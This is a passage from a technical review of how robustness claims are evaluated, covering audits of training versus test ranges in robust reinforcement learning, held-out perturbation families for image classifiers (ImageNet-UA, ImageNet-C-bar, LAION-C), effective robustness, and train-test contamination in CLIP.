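*Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) reports an experiment that used training data from a half-cheetah with altered joint movement, then tested changes to joint movement and body shape, among others. The method was more sensitive to changes in body shape than in joint movement, and lost 42.1% of its score at the easiest level of body-shape change. Two rival methods lost 62.4% and 78.9%. The method may have coped better with joint changes because the training data came from a robot with altered joints, but the body-shape changes may simply have been harsher.

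### Assumed sets without physical ranges

Some assumed sets contain probability distributions rather than lengths or masses, which makes the third step of the audit harder. Hwang and Hong (2023), in *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning*, start with a set in which the system follows the nominal simulator with probability 1 − R and may jump to any state with probability R. They consider many of these jumps implausible, since a gust of wind pushes a drone to a nearby position rather than across the map. Their set therefore allows jumps only to states that the simulator can reach from the current one in one step.

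Hwang and Hong explicitly assume that the test environment comes from the uncertainty set. Their narrower set is more realistic in most cases, but it leaves out any real fault that moves the system in a way the simulator never does, so a test of such a fault would be outside the set no matter how large R was.

Kim and Sreenath define their uncertainty set with KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The set contains every model of the robot's physics whose predictions diverge from the nominal model's by at most ε. An auditor cannot directly compare ε with a test condition such as a 20% heavier robot.

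In a simulator without randomness, converting between the two doesn't help either. The nominal model predicts exactly one next state, so if the heavier robot moves to a slightly different state, that state has zero probability under the nominal model and the divergence is infinite. By this definition, even a tiny change in mass falls outside the set if it affects the robot's movement. Comparing the tests with the training conditions is more useful. For Kim and Sreenath, those conditions include a collection of simulators with varied physical parameters.

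*When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) also assumes a set of distributions and tests physical changes of increasing size. The robust methods' advantage over a non-robust one grew steadily as the changes got larger. This is useful evidence about performance, but it doesn't show where the assumed set ends.

### A completed audit

Mankowitz and colleagues published their training and test values for all nine tasks, so their paper is a good one to audit. Each task varied one parameter. The last column gives the distance from the edge of the training range to the farthest test value, as a percentage of the value at that edge.

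| Task and parameter | Training values | Test values | Same range | Beyond the range | Farthest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, first pole length | 1.0, 1.025, 1.05 | 1.15, 1.2, 1.25 | 0 | 3 | 19% |
| Cart-pole balance, pole length | 0.5, 1.9, 2.1 | 2.0, 2.2, 2.3 | 1 | 2 | 10% |
| Cart-pole swing-up, pole length | 1.0, 1.4, 1.7 | 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 | 2 | 1 | 6% |
| Cheetah run, torso length | 0.4, 0.45, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.325, 0.35 | 0 | 3 | 25% |
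| Hopper hop, calf length | 0.32, 0.33, 0.34 | 0.4, 0.45, 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 47% |
| Hopper stand, calf length | 0.32, 0.33, 0.34 | 0.4, 0.475, 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 47% |
| Pendulum swing-up, arm length | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 | 0 | 3 | 42% |
| Walker run, thigh length | 0.225, 0.2375, 0.25 | 0.35, 0.375, 0.4 | 0 | 3 | 60% |
| Walker walk, thigh length | 0.225, 0.2375, 0.25 | 0.35, 0.375, 0.4 | 0 | 3 | 60% |

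Of the 27 test conditions, 24 are outside the design range and three are inside it. None uses a new parameter, mechanism or source. The robust controllers did better than the ordinary ones on all nine tasks, so the paper supports the claim that they better handle moderate changes in the length of one body part or pole. It gives no evidence about friction, sensor noise or a real robot.

Mankowitz and colleagues describe an additional, larger test set as extending to significant perturbations outside the training set. For the cart-pole, however, all eight lengths in that set (0.5 to 1.9 m) fall within the training range of 0.5 to 2.1 m, and two of them are training values. For the pendulum, three of the six lengths in the larger set fall outside the training range.

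### Signs of hidden overlap

Inconsistencies in a paper's reported test conditions are a reason to ask for the configuration files. Mankowitz and colleagues give the cart-pole test lengths as 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 m in the main text but 2.0, 2.2 and 2.3 m in their table. If the text is right, one of the tests repeats a training value. The same table also lists the pendulum's main test values as ball masses in kilograms, while the text gives them as lengths in meters.

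Another sign is that the same code generates both the training and the test conditions. New random draws from that code can look like independent evidence, but they repeat all its assumptions. A different generator can change the result even within the same range. Gu and colleagues disturbed the observations of a simulated four-legged robot with noise between 0.2 and 0.8, and noise chosen by a language model lowered the robot's score more than uniform random noise did.

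Shared tuning is harder to spot because the overlap comes from how developers choose settings rather than from the training conditions. Xie and colleagues ran each risk-averse method at four levels of caution, and their full tables show that they reported the best of the four scores on the same 20 uncertainty sets used for testing. On a four-legged robot called Minitaur, SIRSA's worst-case score was 187.8 at the chosen level and between 149.6 and 169.1 at the other three. The rival risk-averse methods got the same benefit, so the ranking among them may be fair, but the scores are probably too high. Choosing the level on separate uncertainty sets would have avoided this.

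Errors in a shared simulator affect both design and test, whatever the grade, unless the test uses a new source. RRLS and all nine of Mankowitz and colleagues' tasks use MuJoCo for both training and testing. Running the finished controller in a second physics engine is a fairly easy way to look for errors such as a wrong model of the contact between a foot and the floor, although the two engines may share some simplifications.

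## Testing on kinds of perturbation left out of training

Testing on a held-out family of perturbations is stricter than testing on a 1.32 m pole, which only extends a change the designers had already considered. Much of this work uses image classifiers because researchers can easily alter an image in many different ways.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained classifiers to read handwritten digits from a standard collection called MNIST. They used two families. L∞ noise may change every pixel, but none by more than a fixed limit. The other family shifts the digit by up to 3 pixels and rotates it by up to 30 degrees. In both, an adversary looks for the most damaging perturbation of each image. The classifiers' accuracy was:

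| Training family | Tested on L∞ noise | Tested on shifts and rotations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L∞ noise | 91.4% | 0.2% |
| Shifts and rotations | 0.0% | 94.6% |
| Both | 89.6% | 85.6% |

The scores of 91.4% and 94.6% come from in-set tests, and either would look good in a report. The 0.2% and 0.0% beside them come from held-out families and show that neither kind of training gave useful protection against the other kind of attack. The last row has no held-out test because that classifier trained on both families.

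### Designing a held-out test

Evaluators should group perturbations by mechanism, because perturbations with different names can be nearly the same. ImageNet-C, a widely used benchmark of 15 image corruptions, includes Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise. Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020), in *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, point out that these three are correlated. A developer who trains on two of them and tests on the third is barely testing on a new kind of perturbation, so all three belong in one group.

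The next step is to calibrate the strength of each family, since a family can look harmless if the evaluator sets its strength too low. Gulshad and colleagues adjusted six natural perturbations and one adversarial attack until each lowered an ordinary classifier's accuracy by 10 percentage points, then trained on one perturbation at a time and tested on the others. Training on elastic deformation, wave distortion or occlusion generalized best to unseen perturbations, while adversarial training made classifiers perform worse on natural ones.

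Matching the damage at one strength may not be enough. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) used a range of strengths for each of five families of perturbation, for 32 attacks in all. At the lowest strength, a classifier trained against the attack should do about as well as an ordinary classifier does on clean images. At the highest, the attack should cut accuracy sharply even after such training, or alter the image enough to confuse people. When the researchers deliberately chose unequal ranges, two of the families looked stronger than they were. Testing the full range also showed that training against strong elastic deformation improved accuracy against it but reduced accuracy against every other family, which a test at one strength would have missed.

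Developers also have to keep the held-out family out of tuning. If they want feedback on unfamiliar perturbations during development, they need a second family, which should not closely resemble the one reserved for the final test.

Testing a family of adversarial perturbations requires more than one search method. Many attacks follow the gradient, which indicates how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. Some classifiers learn to make the gradient uninformative without becoming robust, which is called gradient masking. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST classifier against three types of noise. It appeared to resist all three, but gradient-free attacks cut its accuracy to 52%.

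The results belong in a matrix like the one above, with a row for each training family and a column for each test family. A mean alone can hide failures. The classifier trained on L∞ noise averages about 46% across its two tests but fails almost completely on one of them.

### ImageNet-UA

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) turned this kind of test into a benchmark called ImageNet-UA. The first version scored 48 models against eight attacks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Three of the attacks add noise under different limits. L∞ caps the change to any one pixel value, L1 caps the total size of all the changes, and L2 caps the square root of the sum of their squares. The other five warp the image, alter its JPEG-compressed form, or add fog, snow or a striped texture called Gabor noise.

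The benchmark's score is UAR, short for Unforeseen Attack Robustness. For attack A and model M, it is

UAR(A, M) = 100 × [sum over six strengths of Acc(A, ε, M)] / [sum over six strengths of ATA(A, ε)]

Here Acc is the model's accuracy under the attack at strength ε, and ATA is the best accuracy a reference classifier reached at that strength after training against the same attack. In an invented example, a model scores 60, 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10% at the six strengths, a total of 210. If the reference scores total 375, UAR is 56. A score near 100 means the model resists the attack about as well as one trained on it.

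Almost every model would pass at a single low attack strength and fail at a single high one, and two defenses can swap ranks in between. Averaging over six strengths makes the result depend less on any one choice. Dividing by ATA accounts for some attacks being hard to resist even with training, whereas matching attacks by the damage they do to an ordinary classifier does not.

The most striking result was for L∞ adversarial training, then the most common defense. The training limit below is on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, and the last column averages the six attacks other than L∞ and L2.

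| L∞ training limit | UAR on L∞ attacks | Mean UAR on six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

A developer who tested only on L∞ attacks would have chosen a limit of 16 over a limit of 4 and ended up with a model that did worse against the other families. Training against L2 noise worked better, with a held-out mean of up to 50.7. AugMix, which trains without an adversary on random mixtures of simple image alterations, raised the mean for a standard classifier from 13.2 to 23.2.

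By 2023 Kaufmann and colleagues had expanded the benchmark to 19 attacks, 18 of them new. Eight are for testing, including simulated wood grain, digital glitches and kaleidoscope patterns. Developers may tune on the other 11 but may not use the test attacks to build a defense. A new score, UA2, is the mean accuracy over the eight test attacks at one medium strength, with separate versions for low and high strengths. It is easier to read than UAR, but it doesn't average over strengths or compare results with a trained reference.

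The later version does not show whether stronger L∞ training still hurts, because its limits stop at 8. In the first version, the held-out mean barely changed between limits of 4 and 8 and fell only above 8. In the later version, UA2 rises from 7.9% to 10.0% over the same range, and L2 training again does better, at 13.9%.

The later version did show that an L∞ score can be a poor predictor of robustness to other attacks. ConvNeXt-V2, a large classifier with no adversarial training, scored 0.0% against L∞ attacks and 19.2% on UA2. A related model trained against L∞ attacks scored 58.0% and 22.3%. The two models differ in size and pretraining, so this is not a clean comparison, but the gap between them was 58 points on L∞ attacks and only about 3 on UA2. The best model on UA2, DINOv2, reached 27.7%. These scores are old and a poor guide to current models, but it remains true that a score on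 the training family can rise while scores on other families fall.

### A proof that two kinds of robustness can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh proved that in some problems better training cannot remove such trade-offs. In their example, a classifier must guess a label, +1 or −1, from one strong feature, which equals the label most of the time, and many weak ones. Each weak feature is a noisy number whose average is slightly above zero for label +1 and slightly below zero for label −1.

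To put numbers on it, suppose that the strong feature is right 95% of the time and that there are 100 weak features, each with a mean of 0.2 or −0.2 and a standard deviation of 1. An L∞ attacker may move every feature by up to 0.4. An L1 attacker may make changes that add up to 2. Two simple classifiers then have these accuracies:

| Classifier | No attack | L∞ attack | L1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
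| Uses the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Adds up the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 96.4% |

The L1 attacker can use its whole budget to flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but the same budget hardly changes the sum of 100 weak features. The L∞ attacker cannot flip the strong feature, but it can shift every weak feature enough to change the sign of its mean.

No classifier can do well against both attackers. Suppose the L∞ attacker takes examples labeled +1 and lowers every weak feature by 0.4. The weak features now look exactly like those of label −1, while the strong feature still points to +1. The L1 attacker can produce the same combination from examples labeled −1 by flipping only the strong feature. A classifier cannot tell the two cases apart, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same holds with the labels swapped. The error rates against the two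 attackers therefore add up to at least 1, so their average is at least one half, which is no better than always answering +1.

Tramèr and Boneh proved a nearly identical result for L∞ noise and small rotations. A designer therefore cannot assume that robustness to one family of perturbations will help with another, or even that it will do no harm. They note that their distribution is much simpler than real data, so the conflict may be avoidable for photographs.

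### Training on several families at once

An obvious remedy is to train on all the families together. Tramèr and Boneh tried this in two ways, training either on the most damaging attack for each image or on every attack. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, their best classifier reached 61.1% accuracy against an adversary free to choose L∞ or L1 noise for each image. Classifiers trained separately on each type of noise reached 71.0% on L∞ and 66.2% on L1, so a single classifier with no trade-off could have reached 66.2%. Combining the families therefore lowered accuracy by about 5 points.

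Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, improved the search for the worst attack. Earlier methods searched each perturbation family separately and compared the results at the end. Their method considers every family at each step and takes the step that increases the loss most. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy against the union of L∞, L2 and L1 attacks from 40.6% to 47.0%.

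These gains are useful, but the tests stay inside the assumed set, because the classifiers trained on the same families they were tested on. An adversary can get outside the set just by combining families. Tramèr and Boneh took classifiers that had trained on each family separately and attacked them with a smaller rotation and weaker L∞ noise on the same image. Accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.

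The evidence on perturbation families outside the union is mixed. In the first version of ImageNet-UA, training on L∞ and L2 together took twice the computation of L2 training alone and raised the held-out mean only from 50.7 to 50.9. In the later version, Kaufmann and colleagues report that a method that learns which noise to train on raised the held-out score on CIFAR-10 from 21.4% to 51.1%. But elsewhere they list 45.8% for L2 training of the same network design on CIFAR-10. If that is the right baseline, the gain is about 5 points rather than 30.

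### When robustness carries over

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, worked out a condition under which robustness does extend to an attack that the developers did not foresee. Let S be the set of perturbations used in training and T a larger set that contains S and is available to the attacker. They split the classifier into a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final step that turns those numbers into a label. The variation of h over T is

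V(h, T) = average over images of [largest distance between h(x₁) and h(x₂)]

where x₁ and x₂ are any two versions of the same image that T allows. If the final step and the loss function both respond smoothly to the features, then

loss under T − loss under S ≤ c × V(h, T)

where the constant c depends on how sharply they respond. A classifier whose features hardly move under any perturbation in T therefore loses little when the attacker switches from S to T.

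Developers do not know T, so they cannot measure V(h, T). Dai and colleagues address this with an expansion function, which gives an upper bound on the variation over T based on the variation over S. This bound shrinks to zero as the variation over S does. If such a function exists, developers can protect against T by reducing the variation over S, which they can measure.

An expansion function does not always exist. If S contains only the clean image, every feature extractor has zero variation over S, which gives no information about T. Dai and colleagues proved that an expansion function exists when h is linear, S and T consist of the L-type noises described above, and h does not respond vastly more to some directions of change than to others. The last condition rules out an extractor that varies little in the directions S covers and a lot in the rest. For neural networks, they have only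 measurements. Across 315 saved versions of a network, a straight line with a fairly small slope was enough to bound the variation over T, but only for L∞ and L2 noise, which are closely related mathematically.

They also used the theory to design a training method that penalizes variation over S. For a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on L∞ noise, the penalty raised accuracy against a union of stronger noise, warping and recoloring from 2.48% to 12.59%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 82.83% to 72.91%. When Kaufmann and colleagues tested the penalty on attacks from their own benchmark, it raised another defense's held-out score from 26.2% to 29.5%.

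The weak point is that the condition depends on T. A developer who doesn't know which attacks are coming cannot check that an expansion function exists for them, so the theory gives a reason to try the method but doesn't replace a held-out test. *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to adversarial examples, similarly argues that researchers still understand little about which other attacks a given defense will resist.

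### Measuring how close training came to the test

Developers can leave a corruption out of training and still train on something very similar. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) studied this in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, which looks at data augmentation, the practice of adding randomly altered copies of images to the training data. None of their augmentations included motion blur, but some overlaid shifted copies of an image, which looks much like blur. Classifiers trained this way did far better on motion blur than classifiers trained on color changes.

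Their measure of this resemblance is the Minimal Sample Distance. It works in three steps:

1. Pass clean and altered images through a network trained without the augmentations under study, and record the average change in its internal features. This gives each alteration a position in a feature space.
2. Average the positions of many random samples of the test corruption.
3. Draw many samples of the training augmentation and find the distance from that average to the nearest one.

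The distance is the minimum over sampled augmentations a of ‖f(a) − mean f(c)‖, where f gives the position and the mean is over samples c of the corruption.

The measure uses the nearest sample rather than the average one because a network can learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero. A corruption that makes up even 1% of training has therefore not been held out.

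"On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness" compared 512 augmentation schemes on the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, the small-image counterpart of ImageNet-C. For 12 of the 15, the rank correlation between a scheme's distance from the corruption and its error was above 0.6, so schemes closer to the corruption usually did better on it. Brightness was one of the three exceptions.

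They then built a benchmark of unfamiliar corruptions, ImageNet-C-bar. From 30 new corruptions they selected the 10 least similar to ImageNet-C, and set the strengths so that an ordinary classifier made about as many errors on both benchmarks. Every augmentation method they tested did worse on the new one:

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain over ordinary training, old → new |
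|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 → 2.0 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 → 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 → 1.1 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 → 9.4 |

The rise in error ranged from 0.7 to 7.3 percentage points. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the image, lost most of its advantage, while the broader methods kept more than half of theirs. Five other robust models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop in accuracy, so the rise probably came from the augmentations' resemblance to the old benchmark, not just from the new corruptions being harder.

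The distance measure can be wrong. It placed one of the new corruptions, a type of noise, far from impulse noise, although Mintun and colleagues consider the two conceptually similar. Evaluators can use the measure to find suspicious resemblances, but they should also look at the altered images.

### Leaving out one type of robot error

In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied held-out testing to robot world models, which predict what will happen if a robot takes a given action. Developers use these predictions to plan and to test controllers, so a model that predicts success for bad actions is dangerous. One released model gave a success score above 0.5 to 79% of action sequences that failed.

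To repair it, Xu and colleagues took successful demonstrations and altered the robot's actions in six ways, such as loosening the grip or tilting the wrist. They ran the altered actions in a simulator to see which failed, then trained the model on the results. The share of failures that it scored as successes fell to 30%. The failures in that test were new, but they came from the same six types of alteration, at the same severities, as the training data.

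Their leave-one-type-out test is more demanding. For each of five types, they removed every altered example of that type from the added training data and trained two new models. They then tested the new models on two groups of failures of the removed type. The table gives the percentage of failures scored as successes, first for the released model and then for the two new ones.

| Type left out | Group A | Group B |
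|---|---|---|
| Insufficient grip | 80.6 → 45.2, 19.4 | 60.0 → 24.0, 40.0 |
| Premature release | 88.9 → 41.7, 55.6 | 51.6 → 22.6, 22.6 |
| Contact oscillation | 92.3 → 53.8, 69.2 | 57.9 → 57.9, 57.9 |
| Wrist tilt | 83.3 → 75.0, 75.0 | 57.6 → 69.7, 69.7 |
| Carry slip | 100 → 0, 0 | 16.7 → 16.7, 16.7 |

The repair carried over fairly well to insufficient grip and premature release, but made predictions worse for wrist tilt in group B. The samples are small. The repair added four mistakes on group B's 33 wrist-tilt failures, and the carry-slip results come from one failure in group A and six in group B.

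The pattern may arise because some types resemble each other. A loose grip and an early release both end with the robot dropping the object, so leaving out one still leaves a similar error in training. Wrist tilt has no similar type among the six. Leaving both grip errors out of training would test this explanation.

A model can also score a smaller share of failures as successes because it predicts failure more often for all actions. In the main experiment, with all six types in training, the share of successful wrist-tilt actions that the model wrongly predicted would fail rose from 35.0% to 68.4%. The leave-one-type-out results cover only failed actions, so they cannot show whether the model distinguishes failures from successes better or just predicts failure more often. A fuller test would also score successful actions of the left-out type.

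### Choosing and protecting held-out families

The choice of which families to hold out can change the result. Mintun and colleagues calculated that if their new benchmark lacked two of its ten corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have error rates of 57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4% for ordinary training, so their small remaining advantage would almost vanish. Evaluators should fix the list of families and the reasons for it before seeing any scores. Records of past failures in the field are a better guide for choosing families than the effects an image library happens to offer.

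The number of families also limits what a good result can show. If a system passes on eight held-out families, the 95% upper limit on the share of families it would fail is 31%, by the formula given earlier for a run of passed tests. Testing each family on 50,000 images instead of 1,000 does not lower that limit, because the uncertainty is about untested families. Even the 31% figure is valid only if the eight are a random sample of the families the system will meet, and hand-picked families are not.

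A held-out family also stops being an independent test once developers see the score and change the system in response, even if nobody trains on it. Mintun and colleagues argue for separate validation and test sets of corruptions, as is normal for images, and warn that ImageNet-C's validation corruptions are too similar to its test corruptions for this purpose. Publishing a benchmark makes the problem worse because developers can then train on corruptions from its generator. Training data gathered from the web may also already contain natural versions of those corruptions. It is safest for an evaluation team to keep at least one family private, use it for a single release decision, and then replace it.

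## Checking whether a benchmark is still outside the training data

Researchers call a test "out-of-distribution" when its data differ in kind from the data a model trained on, so the same test can be out-of-distribution for one model and not for another. ImageNet-C was out-of-distribution for most image classifiers in 2019, because they had trained on ImageNet's fairly clean photographs, and heavy blur and noise first appeared in the test. Many later models trained on hundreds of millions of images from the web, where blurred and noisy pictures are common, so ImageNet-C is much closer to an in-set test for them.

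Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, compared two training sets: ImageNet's own, and LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. They estimated how many test images had a near-duplicate in each:

| Test set | Near-duplicate in ImageNet training data | Near-duplicate in LAION-400M |
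|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white drawings) | 0.04% | 3.1% |
| ImageNet validation photographs | 2.67% | 0.14% |

By this count, the drawings are a more familiar test than the photographs for a model trained on LAION-400M, and the reverse is true for a model trained on ImageNet.

For a web-trained model, the training data serve as the assumed set. Nobody chose the conditions in those data one by one, so an auditor has to find out what the data contain rather than read the conditions from a configuration file, as they could for a simulated robot.

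### LAION-C

For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found web images with similar noise, blur, weather effects and digital artifacts. A high ImageNet-C score could therefore mean that a model handles unfamiliar damage well, or only that it saw similar damage in training. To separate these explanations, they built a benchmark from six distortions meant to be rare even on the web. Scores are the percentage of images classified correctly, averaged over five distortion strengths.

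| Distortion | What it does to the image | Best model | Best human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile of a grid with a photo of similar average color | 53.6 | 58.0 |
| Glitched | Shifts blocks sideways and misaligns the color channels | 78.2 | 78.7 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image in short vertical strokes | 58.2 | 55.3 |
| Geometric shapes | Covers it with up to 1,000 shapes | 81.0 | 40.4 |
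| Stickers | Covers it with up to 1,200 small patches from other photos | 53.4 | 35.7 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of squares in a checkerboard pattern | 98.6 | 63.4 |

Li and colleagues tested a larger pool of distortions on models and kept those that were hard enough. They set the maximum strength so that either people or a standard model could only guess. Because they selected distortions for difficulty, a low score is weak evidence of how a model would handle a new distortion chosen for other reasons.

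The LAION-C paper also measured novelty with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of image features in two datasets. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. The larger distance isn't conclusive evidence of novelty, because making a familiar distortion stronger could also raise it. Photo mosaics and glitch art are established styles online, so a keyword search for LAION-C's own distortions would also be useful.

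The researchers tested 58 vision models, along with the general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The best model, from the EVA family, averaged 67.5%. GPT-4o scored 54.1%, and an older ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%. The 19 human participants, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds, averaged 47.0%. Counting only the best participant on each distortion raises the human average to 55.2%.

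The best models roughly matched or beat the best person on five of the six new LAION-C distortions. They should have done badly if they had merely learned the old ImageNet-C corruptions, so this is good evidence that exposure doesn't explain every high ImageNet-C score. A fine-tuning experiment also supports this. One large model averaged 57% before it trained on the LAION-C distortions and 88% afterwards, so heavy exposure raised its score by about 30 points. No model without that training came near 88%.

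The models' largest leads were on distortions that hide the object or change its brightness. At full strength, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suggest that some models classify such images from the background. A model that identifies a boat by the water around it could still fail on a boat in a driveway.

ImageNet-C retains some value for comparing models. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on it, the rank correlation with LAION-C was 0.66.

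### Effective robustness

LAION-C tests artificial distortions, and success on those may not carry over to ordinary changes in what a camera sees. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) examined this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* by testing 204 ImageNet models of the time under 213 conditions. Synthetic shifts alter existing images, for example by adding noise. Natural shifts use unaltered images from another source, such as ImageNetV2, a later attempt to collect an ImageNet test set in the same way as the original.

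More accurate models tend to do better on every test, so a higher score under a shift may reflect general accuracy rather than robustness. Taori and colleagues give the example of a model that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The latter scores higher on the shifted test but loses 14 points instead of 5. To separate accuracy from robustness, they fitted a trend to 78 standard models and defined the effective robustness of a model f as

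ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted test, and β gives the shifted accuracy that the trend predicts from acc₁. A model on the trend line has an effective robustness of zero.

A training method can have positive effective robustness and still reduce accuracy on shifted data. On one test that compares neighboring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But they scored 8.5 points lower on the shifted frames than comparable models without that training, because they were less accurate overall. Taori and colleagues call this second comparison relative robustness and recommend reporting both measures.

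They found little or no transfer of robustness from synthetic to natural shifts. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. One exception was a model trained with two synthetic techniques, DeepAugment and AugMix, which had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects.

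Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, but the gains were uneven. In the best case on ImageNetV2, it reduced the accuracy drop from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Training another model on 300 times as much data as usual produced no gain.

### Where CLIP's gains came from

OpenAI's CLIP brought much larger gains in 2021. It learns to match web images with their captions, and can then classify pictures zero-shot, meaning without training on the benchmark's own examples. CLIP models shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on natural shifts by up to 75%. The worry was that their training data from the web already included images much like the test images.

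Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) first measured each test image's similarity to its nearest neighbor in the training data, on a scale with a maximum of 1. CLIP correctly classified 35% of sketches whose nearest neighbor scored 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a near-perfect match. This correlation doesn't show that similar training images caused the higher accuracy, since typical-looking sketches may be both easier to recognize and more common online.

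They then retrained CLIP after removing, for each test sketch, every training image that resembled it more than the closest ImageNet image did. This took out 8.3 million of about 201 million images and lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. The ImageNet trend predicts roughly 14% for a model with the same standard accuracy, so CLIP still had an effective robustness of about 31 points. They concluded that close resemblance between training and test images could not explain most of CLIP's performance.

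The earlier experiment's filter removed lookalikes of the test images but left many other drawings. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found that at least 6.4% of a dataset filtered in this way still consisted of renditions. The paper distinguishes sample contamination, where the training data contains copies of test images, from domain contamination, where it contains other images in the same style. The earlier experiment dealt only with sample contamination.

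To remove the whole style, they labeled thousands of images by hand and trained a classifier to separate natural images from renditions. They then trained CLIP on three sets of 57 million images and tested it on benchmarks cleaned with the same classifier:

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
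| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing less than a quarter of the natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and barely changed accuracy on natural images. Even the 17.8% may be too high. The researchers set their filter to 98% precision, so about a million images in the "natural" set may not have belonged there.

The later experiment is better evidence about robustness because it holds out a whole family of images rather than only the closest matches. CLIP's success on drawings and paintings came largely from training on such images, but its advantage on unusual photographs did not. A model trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness on the unusual photographs as one trained on ordinary LAION data, and removing lookalikes in the 2023 experiment had also hardly affected results on those tests.

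In several test sets, including ImageNet-R, at least 5% of the images came from the wrong domain. After the researchers removed these images, the model trained only on natural images scored 17.8% on renditions, down from 22.0%, probably because some of the removed images were photographs.

### Benchmarks for unseen domains

Research on domain generalization has a similar problem. Researchers train models on several kinds of image, such as photographs and paintings, and test them on a kind left out of training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common testbed of seven datasets and found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best specialized methods.

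Leaving a domain out of fine-tuning doesn't make it unseen if the model started from pretrained weights. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the standard definition of domain generalization requires an unseen test domain but does not address pretraining. A developer can start from CLIP, leave clip art out of fine-tuning, and still have a model that trained on a lot of clip art.

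In *Rethinking Domain Adaptation and Generalization in the Era of CLIP* (2024), CLIP averaged 80.4% across art, clip art and product photos in the OfficeHome benchmark without fine-tuning on any of the benchmark's domains. On another benchmark, DomainNet, a variant of CLIP that uses prior information about the domain scored 73.8% on clip art but only 17.7% on Quickdraw, a set of crude doodles. CLIP may have seen more clip art in training, since clip art is far more common online, but the doodles are also harder to recognize.

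A better test controls the pretraining too. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trains CLIP on several mixtures of data. One contains many domains but not the test domain, while others include some classes from the test domain. It then tests every model on the same combinations of class and domain, none of which appeared in any model's training data. An evaluator can use this design to compare results when a domain is wholly absent from training and when it is partly present.

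Even an unseen domain can be an uninformative test if accuracy on it always rises with accuracy on the training distribution. For the standard models that Taori and colleagues tested, ImageNet accuracy predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy almost perfectly (r² = 1.00 to two decimal places). Testing another such model on ImageNetV2 would add little information, and it would not expose a shortcut that works equally well on both datasets.

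*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) illustrates this with Colored MNIST, a version of MNIST in which each digit's color correlates with its label. A model that relied on color alone would be right about 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in a third, where the correlation is reversed. Standard methods did well in the first two domains and badly in the third. An evaluator who trained on the first domain and tested only on the second could see both scores rise as the model relied more on color.

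Evaluators should include a test in which a suspected shortcut stops working or reverses, and keep that change out of training. In one experiment, adding another domain with reversed colors moved the worst-case score much closer to the typical one, because the models could learn about the reversal from that domain.

### Checks an evaluator can make

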